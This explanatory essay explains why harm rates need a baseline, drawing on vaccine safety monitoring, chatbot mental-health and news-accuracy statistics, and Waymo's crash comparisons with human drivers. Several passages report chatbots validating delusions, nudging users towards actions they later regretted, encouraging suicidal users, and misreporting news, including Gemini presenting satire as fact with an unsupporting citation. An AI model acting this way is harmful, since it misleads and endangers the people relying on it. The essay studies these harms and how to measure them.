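When a health service vaccinates millions of people in a few weeks, some of them will fall ill or die soon afterwards for unrelated reasons. As countries prepared to vaccinate against H1N1 swine flu, Black, Eskola and colleagues (2009) estimated how many such cases to expect in *Importance of background rates of disease in assessment of vaccine safety*. They multiplied a baseline rate by exposure, as in the supplement case. The baseline is the background rate, how often the illness occurs regardless of vaccination. The exposure is the number of people vaccinated times the length of the risk window, the period after the injection in which people would suspect the vaccine. Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, occurs in the UK at a rate of 1.87 cases per 100,000 people a year. Ten million vaccinated people followed for six weeks amount to about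 1.15 million years of observation, so about 21.5 cases would be expected in that time even if the vaccine had no effect on the syndrome.

Officials then divide the number of cases they observe by the number they expect. A ratio near 1 suggests that the vaccine isn't adding cases, and a ratio well above 1 is a reason to look further. As Black and colleagues describe, New Zealand calculated these ratios throughout a mass vaccination campaign against meningitis B, so that scientists and the public could see whether cases exceeded the expected number.

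Israel interrupted its flu vaccination campaign in 2006 after four people died within 24 hours of their injections. All four were at high risk of sudden death because of their age and existing illnesses. A later analysis found that more than 1 in 1,000 such patients die in any given week, so about 20 deaths within 24 hours of vaccination would have been expected by chance. The four deaths were alarming when compared with zero, but they gave no sign of an excess once the expected 20 were taken into account. They didn't show that the vaccine protected anyone either, since the other deaths may have gone unreported.

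An expected number is only as accurate as the background rate used to calculate it. In Finland, the recorded rate of Guillain-Barré syndrome ranges from 0.18 per 100,000 a year in boys to 10.13 in men of 65 and over, so a vaccination campaign for the elderly needs a much higher expected number than one in schools. The expected and observed numbers must also use the same definition of a case. When researchers checked hospital records from an earlier American study, they confirmed 14% of the recorded cases as definite and rejected 31%. If the expected number comes from raw records and the observed number includes only confirmed cases, the comparison can hide a real excess.

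False alarms are common too. *Bias, Precision and Timeliness of Historical (Background) Rate Comparison Methods* reports a test of historical rate comparison on several medical databases. Without adjustment, the method missed fewer than 10% of real effects, but its false alarm rate reached 100% in some scenarios. Adjusting for age and sex, and measuring the background rate around a visit to a doctor, lowered the false alarm rate to about 50%. *Demonstration of background rates of three conditions of interest*, a Canadian analysis, treats more cases than expected as a possible reason to investigate further rather than as proof.

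The swine flu vaccines did cause some cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome. A later meta-analysis in the Lancet, which CME30 summarises, found that the syndrome was 2.35 times as common in the 42 days after vaccination as in a later period. That came to about 16 extra cases per ten million people vaccinated. Someone who dismissed every reported case because about 21 were expected anyway would have missed these 16.

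### The same calculation for a chatbot

OpenAI at one point reported more than 900 million weekly users of ChatGPT, and it has since stated a figure of 1.2 billion. The world suicide rate was 8.9 per 100,000 in 2021, the latest year in the World Health Organization data that UN News (2025) reports. If ChatGPT's users resembled the world's population, and using it had no effect on anyone's risk, the expected number of suicides among them would be:

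1.2 billion × 8.9 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 106,800 a year

106,800 ÷ 52 ≈ 2,050 a week

The answer depends heavily on who the users are. UN News also gives rates for several regions, and the table applies each to 1.2 billion users.

| If users had the suicide rate of | Deaths per 100,000 a year | Expected deaths a week |
|---|---|---|
| The Eastern Mediterranean | 4.0 | 920 |
| The world | 8.9 | 2,050 |
| Europe | 10.1 | 2,330 |
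| Africa | 11.5 | 2,650 |

Users also differ from the general population in age, since few are small children, and they may differ in how distressed they already are. If desperate people turn to chatbots more than others, the expected number of incidents should be higher even if chatbots have no effect on anyone.

This calculation gives only the expected number of suicides among ChatGPT users, so it can't show or rule out an excess without the observed number. To get that number, researchers would have to link people's use of ChatGPT to death records, much as the UK, the US and Denmark link vaccination records to medical records.

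Even a reliable observed total might not show whether ChatGPT increases or reduces deaths. Suppose ChatGPT led to 50 additional deaths a week and prevented none. The weekly total would be 2,100 instead of 2,050, but chance alone would typically move it by about 45 in either direction. Adding up many weeks would reduce the effect of chance, but not the uncertainty in the expected number, which the table shows is far larger than 50. ChatGPT could therefore cause or prevent 2,600 deaths a year without this method detecting it.

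The expected number does help us interpret reports of individual deaths. Some people will die by suicide soon after using ChatGPT even if it harms nobody, so the fact that users have died is weak evidence that ChatGPT is harmful. But if a person's conversations show that a chatbot encouraged them to die, the background rate is no excuse for it.

### Rates published without a comparator

Unlike counts, rates don't automatically grow with use, but a single rate can still be compared only with zero. Three well-known publications about chatbots have this limitation in at least some of their main figures.

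OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users that month, so these shares equal 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

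OpenAI did not claim that ChatGPT had caused any of this. It noted that emotional distress exists in every society, so some of it will appear in conversations as the user base grows. It also warned that its initial estimates might change materially, and that small differences in how something so rare is measured can have a large effect on the results.

Suppose 700 in every million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector finds 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 630 people correctly and about 1,000 by mistake, so the measured share would be 0.16%, more than double the true share of 0.07%. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives to find enough of the real cases, but it gives no error rates for its detector.

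The missing baseline is the share of the same people who would show these signs in a week without ChatGPT. The suicide rate can't serve as this baseline because it counts deaths, and far more people think about suicide than die by it. According to WHO, there may be more than 20 attempts for every adult suicide, and planning or intent is an even broader category. A lower share also wouldn't necessarily be better. If people who had told nobody about their distress started telling a chatbot, and it persuaded them to call a helpline, the 0.15% would rise while fewer people came to harm.

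Some other figures in the same publication do come with a comparison. OpenAI estimates that its updated model's replies about suicide and self-harm fell short of the company's standards 65% less often than those of the August 2025 version. In difficult test conversations on the same subjects, the updated model met the standards 91% of the time, against 77% for the earlier one. These results suggest that some of the earlier version's inadequate replies were avoidable. But they don't measure what happened to users, and the clinicians OpenAI consulted agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time about which replies were desirable.

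Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, looked for a different kind of harm, which they call "disempowerment". A conversation is disempowering in their sense if it moves someone towards inaccurate beliefs, value judgements that aren't really their own, or actions that conflict with their values. For *Who's in Charge?*, they used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025.

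Whether a conversation changed someone depends on what she would have thought or done without it, which is rarely clear from a transcript. Sharma and colleagues therefore mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. The most common severe form was the potential to distort a user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion, which they found in 0.076% of conversations. They calculate that a hypothetical chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily.

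Zero would be a strange standard for disempowerment potential. According to the paper, a visit to the doctor also has this potential, because the doctor controls access to prescriptions and shapes what patients understand about their health. Whether the patient is disempowered depends on how the doctor uses that influence.

The researchers also looked for signs that the potential had been realised. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted distorted beliefs, and in 0.018% they appeared to have taken actions that didn't fit their values. Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably lower bounds, since people often don't recognise a distorted belief or come back to report a regret. But the figure for beliefs isn't a lower bound on how many people the chatbot harmed in the counterfactual sense, because users with reality distortion typically sought validation and built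 on the answers they got, and some might have found the same validation on a forum.

The evidence about actions is somewhat better for judging what would have happened without Claude. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then wrote that they should have listened to their own intuition. In effect, they were saying that without Claude they would have sent something else, or nothing. Hindsight makes such statements unreliable, but they are at least about the right comparison.

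An overall rate also depends on what people use a chatbot for. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in under 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of use. If people started asking Claude about their relationships more often, the overall rate would rise even if Claude didn't change. The overall rate did rise in a separate sample of conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. High-risk subjects became more common, but the rates within those subjects rose too, so the change in subjects can't explain the whole increase. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the increase to any single cause. Possible causes include users becoming more willing to disclose that they were vulnerable and different people starting to leave ratings.

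They also acknowledge that their classifiers sometimes make mistakes and that they saw each conversation in isolation, and they expect rates to differ substantially between chatbots. The last point matters for the figure of 76,000, which comes from applying a rate from Claude to a chatbot of a different size and perhaps with different users.

The third publication is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters assessed 2,709 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Problems with sourcing were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, and 20% had significant problems with accuracy.

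On its website, the EBU summarised this as AI "routinely misrepresents news content", and DW, one of the broadcasters, reported that the assistants misrepresent the news 45% of the time. That goes further than the data, because the 45% includes answers that gave no sources or too little context. Those are real faults, but an answer can have them without misrepresenting anything. The 20% figure for accuracy is closer to what most readers would understand by "misrepresent".

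The report describes its scope more carefully. The journalists tested free versions of the assistants in May and June 2025, when ChatGPT's default model was GPT-4o, and several of the assistants have changed since. With every question, the journalists asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, and broadcasters that normally block AI systems from their websites lifted the block for the test. The questions were based on ones audiences ask and weren't designed to trick the assistants.

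The EBU report includes two useful comparisons. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in an earlier round to 37%, and across all the broadcasters the share ranged from 30% for Perplexity to 76% for Gemini. These figures can help someone choose between assistants, but they don't measure whether people who ask an assistant end up better or worse informed than they would have been without it.

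Measuring the journalism by the same criteria would have helped. The report concedes that all media organisations occasionally make the same type of error, and stresses that they have processes for correcting them, but it doesn't measure how often the errors occur. A future study could mix journalists' answers in with the chatbots' and have people mark them without knowing which were which. The chatbots' 45% rate of significant problems would look very bad if the journalists' rate were 5%, but much less so if it were 40%.

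### No incidents so far

The opposite mistake is to treat a record with no incidents as evidence that a system is safe. The strength of that evidence depends on how much use the record covers.

Suppose each use of a system has the same small chance p of an incident, independently of the others. The chance of no incidents in n uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5% and solve for p:

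(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If nothing goes wrong in n uses, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n.

After a thousand uses without an incident, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. That might be reassuring for a tool with a few hundred users. If 1.2 billion people used it once each, the same rate would mean 3.6 million incidents.

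For rare outcomes, zero incidents in an ordinary experiment is almost no evidence of safety. If 1,000 people use a chatbot for four weeks and none dies by suicide, that is about 77 user-years without a death. The 95% upper bound on their suicide rate is then 3/77 a year, or roughly 3,900 per 100,000, which is more than 400 times the world rate. Lowering the bound to the world rate would take about 34,000 user-years with no deaths, or roughly 440,000 people for four weeks. If the users' real risk equaled the world rate, a group of that size would have three deaths on average and no deaths only 5% of the time.

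The rule of three also assumes that someone would notice an incident. If only one in ten is noticed, the upper bound rises from 3/n to 30/n. In 1.5 million conversations, Sharma and colleagues found no cases where a user had clearly adopted value judgements that weren't her own. The rule gives an upper bound of 2 per million, but only for cases that the user reveals in the same conversation and the classifier detects. The researchers warn against concluding that it doesn't happen, since people can take years to notice that they have lost touch with their own values.

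A change to the system also weakens a clean record. If a company replaces the model behind its chatbot, uses of the old model count towards n only to the extent that the new one behaves the same way.

### What zero is good for

Zero is still useful as a target. Sweden's parliament adopted a road safety policy called Vision Zero in 1997, with the long-term goal that nobody should die or be seriously injured in traffic. Its premise is that drivers will make mistakes, so the people who design roads and vehicles should keep those mistakes from being fatal. With a target of zero, officials don't have to name an acceptable number of deaths, and they have less reason to stop once they have beaten the average.

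A target doesn't measure performance, though. A town that cuts road deaths from ten a year to six has missed a target of zero but made real progress, which shows only when the six is compared with the ten. The target also doesn't help the town decide which safety measure to try first or how much to give up for it. A company that aimed only for its chatbot to cause zero false beliefs about supplements could meet that target by having the chatbot refuse to discuss them, so the company also has to keep track of the people the chatbot's answers help.

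With a baseline of zero, a single case can also be enough to start an investigation. Vaccine reporting already works this way. The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System in the US and the Yellow Card scheme in the UK collect reports of possible side effects. Black and colleagues explain that these systems are designed to detect signals of concern and can't establish what caused a case or how often such cases occur. Investigators can learn from a single report without knowing how many people received the vaccine, but they need the background rate before deciding whether to stop using the vaccine. In Austria, some people called for the HPV vaccine to be withdrawn after a teenage athlete died. Data on sudden deaths among adolescents were available, and the vaccination programme continued.

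Roughly 2,000 suicides a week would be expected among ChatGPT's users. Investigating every death would overwhelm the investigators, and most of the deaths would probably have nothing to do with the chatbot. A narrower trigger for an investigation would be any conversation in which the chatbot gave a kind of reply its maker had trained it to avoid. OpenAI says it trains its models to direct suicidal users to crisis helplines and to avoid affirming delusions. A reply that encourages a suicidal user is a failure whatever happens to her afterwards, so investigators don't need to know what she would have done without it. They can concentrate on why the model produced the reply and whether it would do so again.

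The second premise of the argument against zero also fails for some faults, because a version without the fault was available. In one answer in the EBU study, Gemini repeated jokes from a satirical programme on Radio France as serious news. It cited a video from the Telegraph, a British newspaper, which contained none of the information in the answer. Checking whether the cited source supported the answer would have exposed the problem. Zero may be a realistic standard for faults like this.

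For sourcing problems in general, the evidence supports a less demanding baseline than zero. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% for both Copilot and Perplexity. Two assistants achieved 15% with the technology of mid-2025, so much of Gemini's 72% was probably avoidable, but no assistant in the study came close to zero.

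## Self-driving cars and human drivers compared by crash rate

The rate of harm without the system is usually missing for chatbots, but researchers can estimate it for self-driving cars because police have recorded human drivers' crashes for decades and governments estimate how many miles people drive. Most of the work is making the human data comparable with the robotaxi data.

### Building a human benchmark

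Waymo begins with police crash records and mileage estimates from the counties where its taxis operate. It keeps only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where its taxis have driven too few miles for a comparison. The same filters have to apply to both crashes and miles, because removing freeway miles but keeping freeway crashes would overstate the human crash rate.

The next step adjusts for where the taxis drive within a county. Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown. Their overall rate is 3. If a robotaxi company does three quarters of its driving downtown, human drivers with the same mix would have a rate of 5:

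(0.75 × 6) + (0.25 × 2) = 5

Comparing robotaxis with a citywide human crash rate would be unfair to them if they drive more in areas where crashes are common. Waymo therefore adjusts the human benchmark for location, using many small map areas. It can't adjust for time of day in the same way, because its mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, so the benchmark is too low if robotaxis do more of their driving then than other cars do. In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues used traffic volumes from Inrix, a data company, to build benchmarks that vary by hour and day.

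Police records also miss many crashes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, estimates that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Waymo's benchmark corrects for this by dividing the police-reported rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Without this correction, the benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles would be about 2.56, and Waymo's own rate of 0.67 would be 74% lower than the benchmark instead of 82%. The 32% is a national estimate, and reporting habits may differ between cities. Waymo makes no correction for crashes that cause serious injuries or set off airbags. People presumably fail to report some of those too, so this choice favours the human drivers.

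The last step is to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide. That is one crash in 200 miles, or 0.5 per 100 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that drives 100 miles and then collides with somebody else's car has the same record as each of those drivers. Comparing its rate of 1 per 100 miles with the human rate of 0.5 would make it look twice as dangerous. This error is easy to make because official summaries often give the number of crashes. In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles of driving, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

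Waymo takes the data on its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA. To match the police data, it leaves out crashes in which its car was legally parked or nobody hit it. It includes the rest regardless of who was at fault.

### Waymo's results

Waymo's latest release, which covers data through June 2026, also gives rates for crashes more serious than the average injury crash. The table multiplies each rate by the 271.3 million miles. The published differences were calculated from unrounded rates, so they don't always exactly match the result of subtracting the table's figures.

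| Outcome | Human benchmark per million miles | Waymo per million miles | Expected | Observed | Published difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 1,023 | 182 | 841 fewer (82%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 437 | 79 | 357 fewer (82%) |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 57 | 3 | 55 fewer (95%) |

Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between three crashes and the benchmark of 57, even though three is a small number. The 95% confidence interval for three observed crashes extends to about nine, which would still be 85% below the benchmark.

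Waymo's advantage over human drivers varies by type of crash. Human drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo had 15, a 96% reduction. Kusano and colleagues found the same reduction in January 2025, when the cars had driven 56.7 million miles. For rear-end injury crashes, human drivers would have had 169 and Waymo had 88, a reduction of only 48%. Rear-end crashes make up about half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes.

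The results also differ between cities, mainly because their benchmarks differ. The last column of this table is the difference between the two rates, multiplied by the miles driven.

| Area | Million miles | Human injury benchmark | Waymo's rate | Fewer injury crashes than expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 6.71 | 0.67 | 498 |
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 1.95 | 0.56 | 128 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 2.49 | 0.86 | 109 |
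| Austin | 21.1 | 3.25 | 0.52 | 58 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 6.44 | 0.81 | 49 |

San Francisco accounts for 30% of the miles but 59% of the 841. Waymo's crash rate there is slightly higher than in Phoenix, while the human benchmark, 6.71, is more than three times as high as Phoenix's. The headline number therefore depends heavily on whether that benchmark is right.

Even if every benchmark is right, Waymo prevented 841 crashes only if each of its miles replaced a mile of human driving. Some didn't, because robotaxis also drive empty between rides and carry people who would otherwise have taken a bus. At Waymo's rates, the taxis would increase injury crashes overall if they drove more than about 5.6 miles for each mile of human driving they replaced (3.77 ÷ 0.67). That much extra driving seems unlikely for a taxi service, but less would still reduce the benefit.

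### A separate study by IIHS

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation that American car insurers fund, published its own comparison, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), in July 2026. To account for crashes that people don't report, the IIHS removed robotaxi crashes that a person wouldn't have reported, instead of adding an estimate of unreported crashes to the human total.

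The researchers started with 1,692 records covering July 2021 to December 2024. Many were duplicates, since companies file updates and two companies may have to report the same crash. Removing these left 977 incidents. The researchers then excluded about a quarter of those because they weren't really crashes, didn't happen on a public road or happened while a person was driving. They also excluded two with incomplete descriptions, which left 736.

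They then read the company's description of each crash and judged whether "a reasonable person" would have reported it to the police. They generally decided a crash was not reportable if someone complained of pain but left the scene, and always counted it as reportable if an airbag deployed. They answered yes or maybe for 159 crashes (22%) and, to be cautious, counted every maybe as a yes. Of these crashes, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars.

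Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had a crash rate of 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had a rate of 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%). Its injury crash rate was 81% lower. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars hit another vehicle from behind twice and were hit from behind 13 times. The rate of being hit from behind was 40% lower than for human drivers, but the data are also compatible with no difference.

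The 68% figure depends on a judgement about which crashes a person would report. The sample includes 372 crashes of driverless Waymo cars, or about 7.4 per million miles. That is 83% higher than the human rate of 4.06, but most of the 372 were too minor for the police records that supply the human rate. Teoh and colleagues judged 64 of them reportable, and would have had to judge 203 reportable for Waymo's rate to match the human one.

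One way to test how far off the human readers' judgments might be is to compare them with a language model's. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a single-author preprint, Jang (2026) had a language model apply a written version of the readers' standard. On a sample matched to the IIHS study, the model judged 26.8% of crashes reportable or possibly reportable, against 21.6% for the readers. If Waymo's 64 crashes rose in the same proportion, there would be 79, and its crash rate would still be 61% below that of human drivers.

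The other test uses police involvement, which the federal data record separately. Police were involved in 68% of the crashes that Teoh and colleagues judged reportable, 42% of those they judged maybe reportable and 16% of those they judged not reportable. Adding 16% of Waymo's 308 unreportable crashes to the 64 gives about 113, which would make Waymo's crash rate 44% lower than human drivers'. This test is harsh on Waymo because it adds those crashes without removing the many "reportable" ones that had no police involvement.

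The IIHS study isn't fully independent of Waymo. It uses the company's mileage and its descriptions of its own crashes, and Teoh and Kidd had earlier worked with Waymo researchers and others on a checklist for such studies. Company descriptions can mislead. In Jang's data, the points of contact indicate that a self-driving car was the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, but the language model identified only 7 of them from the companies' descriptions. Still, Teoh and colleagues chose their own benchmark and method for handling minor crashes, and they also found a large reduction.

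### San Francisco and Austin

Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's crash rate in San Francisco was 35% lower than that of human drivers, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there. Much of the gap comes from measuring different outcomes. The 35% figure counts every crash a person would report, including those that only damaged cars. For injury crashes alone, Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's rate was 76% lower (0.31 compared with 1.27 for human drivers), based on only five Waymo crashes.

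The two estimates also cover different periods. Teoh and colleagues counted 25 Waymo crashes in 16 million miles through 2024, while Waymo's figure uses 82.4 million miles through June 2026. Because 25 crashes is a small sample, the 35% reduction is uncertain. If the rate for human drivers is exactly right, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 4% to 58%.

The largest disagreement is over how often people crash. Teoh and colleagues put the human injury rate for San Francisco at 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. Correcting 1.27 for unreported crashes raises it only to 1.87. Some of the remaining difference comes from geography. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urbanised area, including Oakland, although Waymo was operating roughly within San Francisco County. Waymo used county data and gave more weight to the streets where its taxis drive most. Dense city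 streets generally have higher crash rates, so 1.27 is probably too low for the driving Waymo does.

The IIHS benchmark also relies on uncertain mileage. The official estimate of human driving in the San Francisco area rose by 29% between 2023 and 2024, while recorded crashes fell by 4%. Teoh and colleagues suspect a data error or a change in state reporting. If people didn't drive that much more, the human crash rate for 2024 would be higher than calculated, and Waymo's advantage would be larger.

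On the other hand, San Francisco's injury benchmark of 6.71 could be too high. It is 3.4 times Phoenix's, whereas San Francisco's airbag benchmark, which needs no correction for unreported crashes, is only about 1.5 times Phoenix's. Pedestrians and cyclists may explain part of this, since hitting one can cause an injury without setting off an airbag. If San Francisco's injury benchmark were 1.87, the expected total for all five areas would fall from 1,023 crashes to about 624. Waymo's 182 would still be 71% below the expected total, rather than 82%, but the difference would shrink from 841 crashes to about 442.

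Austin is the only city where Teoh and colleagues found a higher crash rate for Waymo than for human drivers, at 3.60 crashes per million miles against 3.48. The paper gives the difference as 3%, while IIHS's press release, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), gives 4%, which matches the unrounded numbers. Waymo's rate is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles. With one crash fewer, it would have been 48% lower than the human rate. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes there than human drivers.

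### Objections to the comparisons

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University and a former NHTSA adviser, calculated in *Assessing Readiness of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2024) that self-driving cars in California had more non-fatal crashes per mile than human drivers. However, Waymo's study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, 2023), found that across 7.1 million miles its cars had 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than human drivers.

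A fair comparison depends mainly on whether the human and robotaxi data include the same kinds of crash. For the 372 Waymo crashes in the IIHS sample, counting all non-fatal crashes makes the cars look worse than human drivers, while counting only police-reportable ones makes them look much better. Human drivers don't report minor contact as reliably as robotaxi companies have to, which weakens Cummings's conclusion as evidence against Waymo. Crashes that cause an injury or deploy an airbag therefore allow a fairer comparison. But this objection to Cummings's conclusion doesn't prove any particular benchmark right, as the two figures for San Francisco show.

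Jalopnik's *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* objects that less than a quarter of the robotaxi data was usable, and that the study compares 89 robotaxi crashes with more than 24 million involving human drivers. The first objection is based on a misreading of the study. Teoh and colleagues kept about three quarters of the incidents, then removed those too minor for a person to report because the human data lack such crashes.

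The imbalance in crash numbers isn't a serious problem either, because most of the uncertainty comes from the smaller sample. Waymo gives the example of a class in which 10 of 20 students fail an exam. Comparing them with a state of 100,000 students instead of a district of 1,000 barely changes the uncertainty. In the IIHS study, the smaller sample is Waymo's 64 driverless crashes, so a larger human sample wouldn't help much. Those 64 crashes are enough to show an overall difference of 68%, but not enough for rare types of crash. Three of them involved cyclists, and Waymo's rate for those could be anything from 62% below the human rate to more than three times as high.

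Empty cars pose a more difficult problem because a robotaxi between rides has nobody inside to injure. Of the 64 Waymo cars, 31 were empty. Only property was damaged in 81% of the crashes with empty cars and 55% of the crashes with occupied cars. Jang found a similar pattern across all companies. Someone was injured in 14% of crashes involving empty self-driving cars, 44% of those involving occupied self-driving cars and 66% of human drivers' crashes. Empty cars accounted for about 42% of the difference in severity between self-driving and human-driven cars.

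Waymo replies that its injury figures include people outside the car, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Crashes that set off an airbag are down by 82%, the same as injury crashes, so empty cars are unlikely to explain most of its advantage. A comparison of driving ability should still adjust for empty cars, because an empty seat doesn't make the software better at avoiding collisions, but a count of injuries on a city's streets should not, because an empty car puts fewer people at risk.

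Companies can also choose a human benchmark that makes their cars look safer. Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors owned, compared its first million driverless miles with 5.6 million miles of human ride-hail driving in San Francisco. The researchers who produced the benchmark estimated that the human drivers crashed once every 15,414 miles, or about 65 times per million miles. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) criticises them for having a "high confidence" crash rate for a small part of the city but choosing a different, higher rate for the whole city, which made human drivers look worse.

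Tesla compares crash rates for cars using its driver-assistance software with a national average. A driver is supposed to supervise the software, so the crash rate for those cars reflects both the person and the software. The national average also covers different roads and older cars. Suppose people have 1 crash per million miles on freeways and 4 on other roads, and do a third of their driving on freeways. Their average is 3. A system that drives exactly as well as they do, but does 90% of its miles on freeways, would have a rate of 1.3. It would look 57% safer even though it prevented no crashes. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (Goodall, 2023) examines Tesla's revisions to crash rates it had already published. Goodall discloses that he has been a paid expert witness for people suing Tesla.

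Most robotaxi companies don't publish enough data to calculate a crash rate. In the IIHS sample, Cruise had 50 crashes that were reportable or possibly reportable, and Zoox had 10. These counts can't show which company's cars crash more often without the number of driverless miles each company drove. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage. Teoh and colleagues recommend requiring companies to report miles by month and location, and whether a human driver was supervising.

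Jang's method compares the mix of crash types, so it doesn't need mileage. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path each make up a much smaller share of self-driving cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. In rear-end crashes above a minimum severity, self-driving cars struck the other vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck, compared with 100 for human drivers. These differences are useful clues about how the cars behave, but they can't establish that a fleet is safe, because a fleet that had every type of crash twice as often as people would have the same mix as people.

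In June 2025, NHTSA raised the damage threshold for crash reports, bringing it closer to the one police use. Companies could therefore report fewer minor crashes even if their cars drive no differently, and future comparisons will have to allow for this. Counts of injury and airbag crashes should be less affected.

All of these comparisons use the average human driver, including people who are drunk or looking at their phones, rather than an attentive one.

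### What the mileage can show about deaths

Americans die in crashes at a rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles, according to the figures that Kalra and Paddock (2016) used in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. They asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate was no higher. By the rule of three, the answer is:

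3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles come very close to the required distance, but that distance is enough only if nobody has died. With one death it rises to about 435 million miles, and with two to about 578 million. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately, but includes any in its count of three or so crashes with a serious injury or death. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the reports through 2024, which cover less than a fifth of the miles Waymo has now driven.

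The RAND benchmark also doesn't match Waymo's driving very well. It counts deaths rather than vehicles in fatal crashes, and covers the whole country, including freeways. In the IIHS data, human drivers had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would have about six involvements over Waymo's distance.

Six expected fatal crashes are too few for a reliable comparison. Suppose human drivers would have six over the same distance and Waymo's cars really have half the rate, so that three would be expected. Waymo would need to have no more than one for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and that would happen only about 20% of the time. The data would therefore probably not show a significant difference even if the cars had halved the rate. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to detect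 a significant difference in fatal crashes.

The 95% reduction in crashes with a serious injury or death is a reason to expect fewer deaths. But it proves there are fewer deaths only if about the same proportion of those crashes are fatal for Waymo as for human drivers.

Waymo has also tested its software on simulations of fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Because these simulations start from human crashes, they may miss dangers specific to driverless cars. In 2023, for example, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and then dragged her along the road.

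## Which human driver to compare with, and how to judge a single crash

On the morning of 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She fell, got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* reports that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, according to the company's model. A fully attentive driver is a higher standard than the average driver in police crash records.

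The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, released preliminary facts in March. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car had just dropped off a passenger outside the school and turned into 24th Street, where five cars were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last car, went round its front and hurried across the road. The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. NTSB confirms the 17 mph but doesn't give a speed at contact, so the 6 mph figure comes from Waymo alone.

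Santa Monica Next, a local outlet, concluded from these facts that the car had probably been speeding moments before the crash (*NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*). That is possible, but the facts don't establish it, because a car that left the slower zone at exactly 15 mph could have reached 17 mph over the next 25 feet with gentle acceleration.

The road safety agency NHTSA opened its own investigation five days after the crash. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the agency mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby, and asks whether the car "exercised appropriate caution". It later asked Waymo for video of the 30 seconds before contact, and asked how the company works out the speed limit in a school zone and how its cars detect groups of children. The public copy of Waymo's response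 leaves out the answers.

Neither agency seems to have reached a conclusion. In March, the NTSB said all aspects of the crash were still under investigation. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), a Reuters report from November, mentions NHTSA's investigation but gives no outcome.

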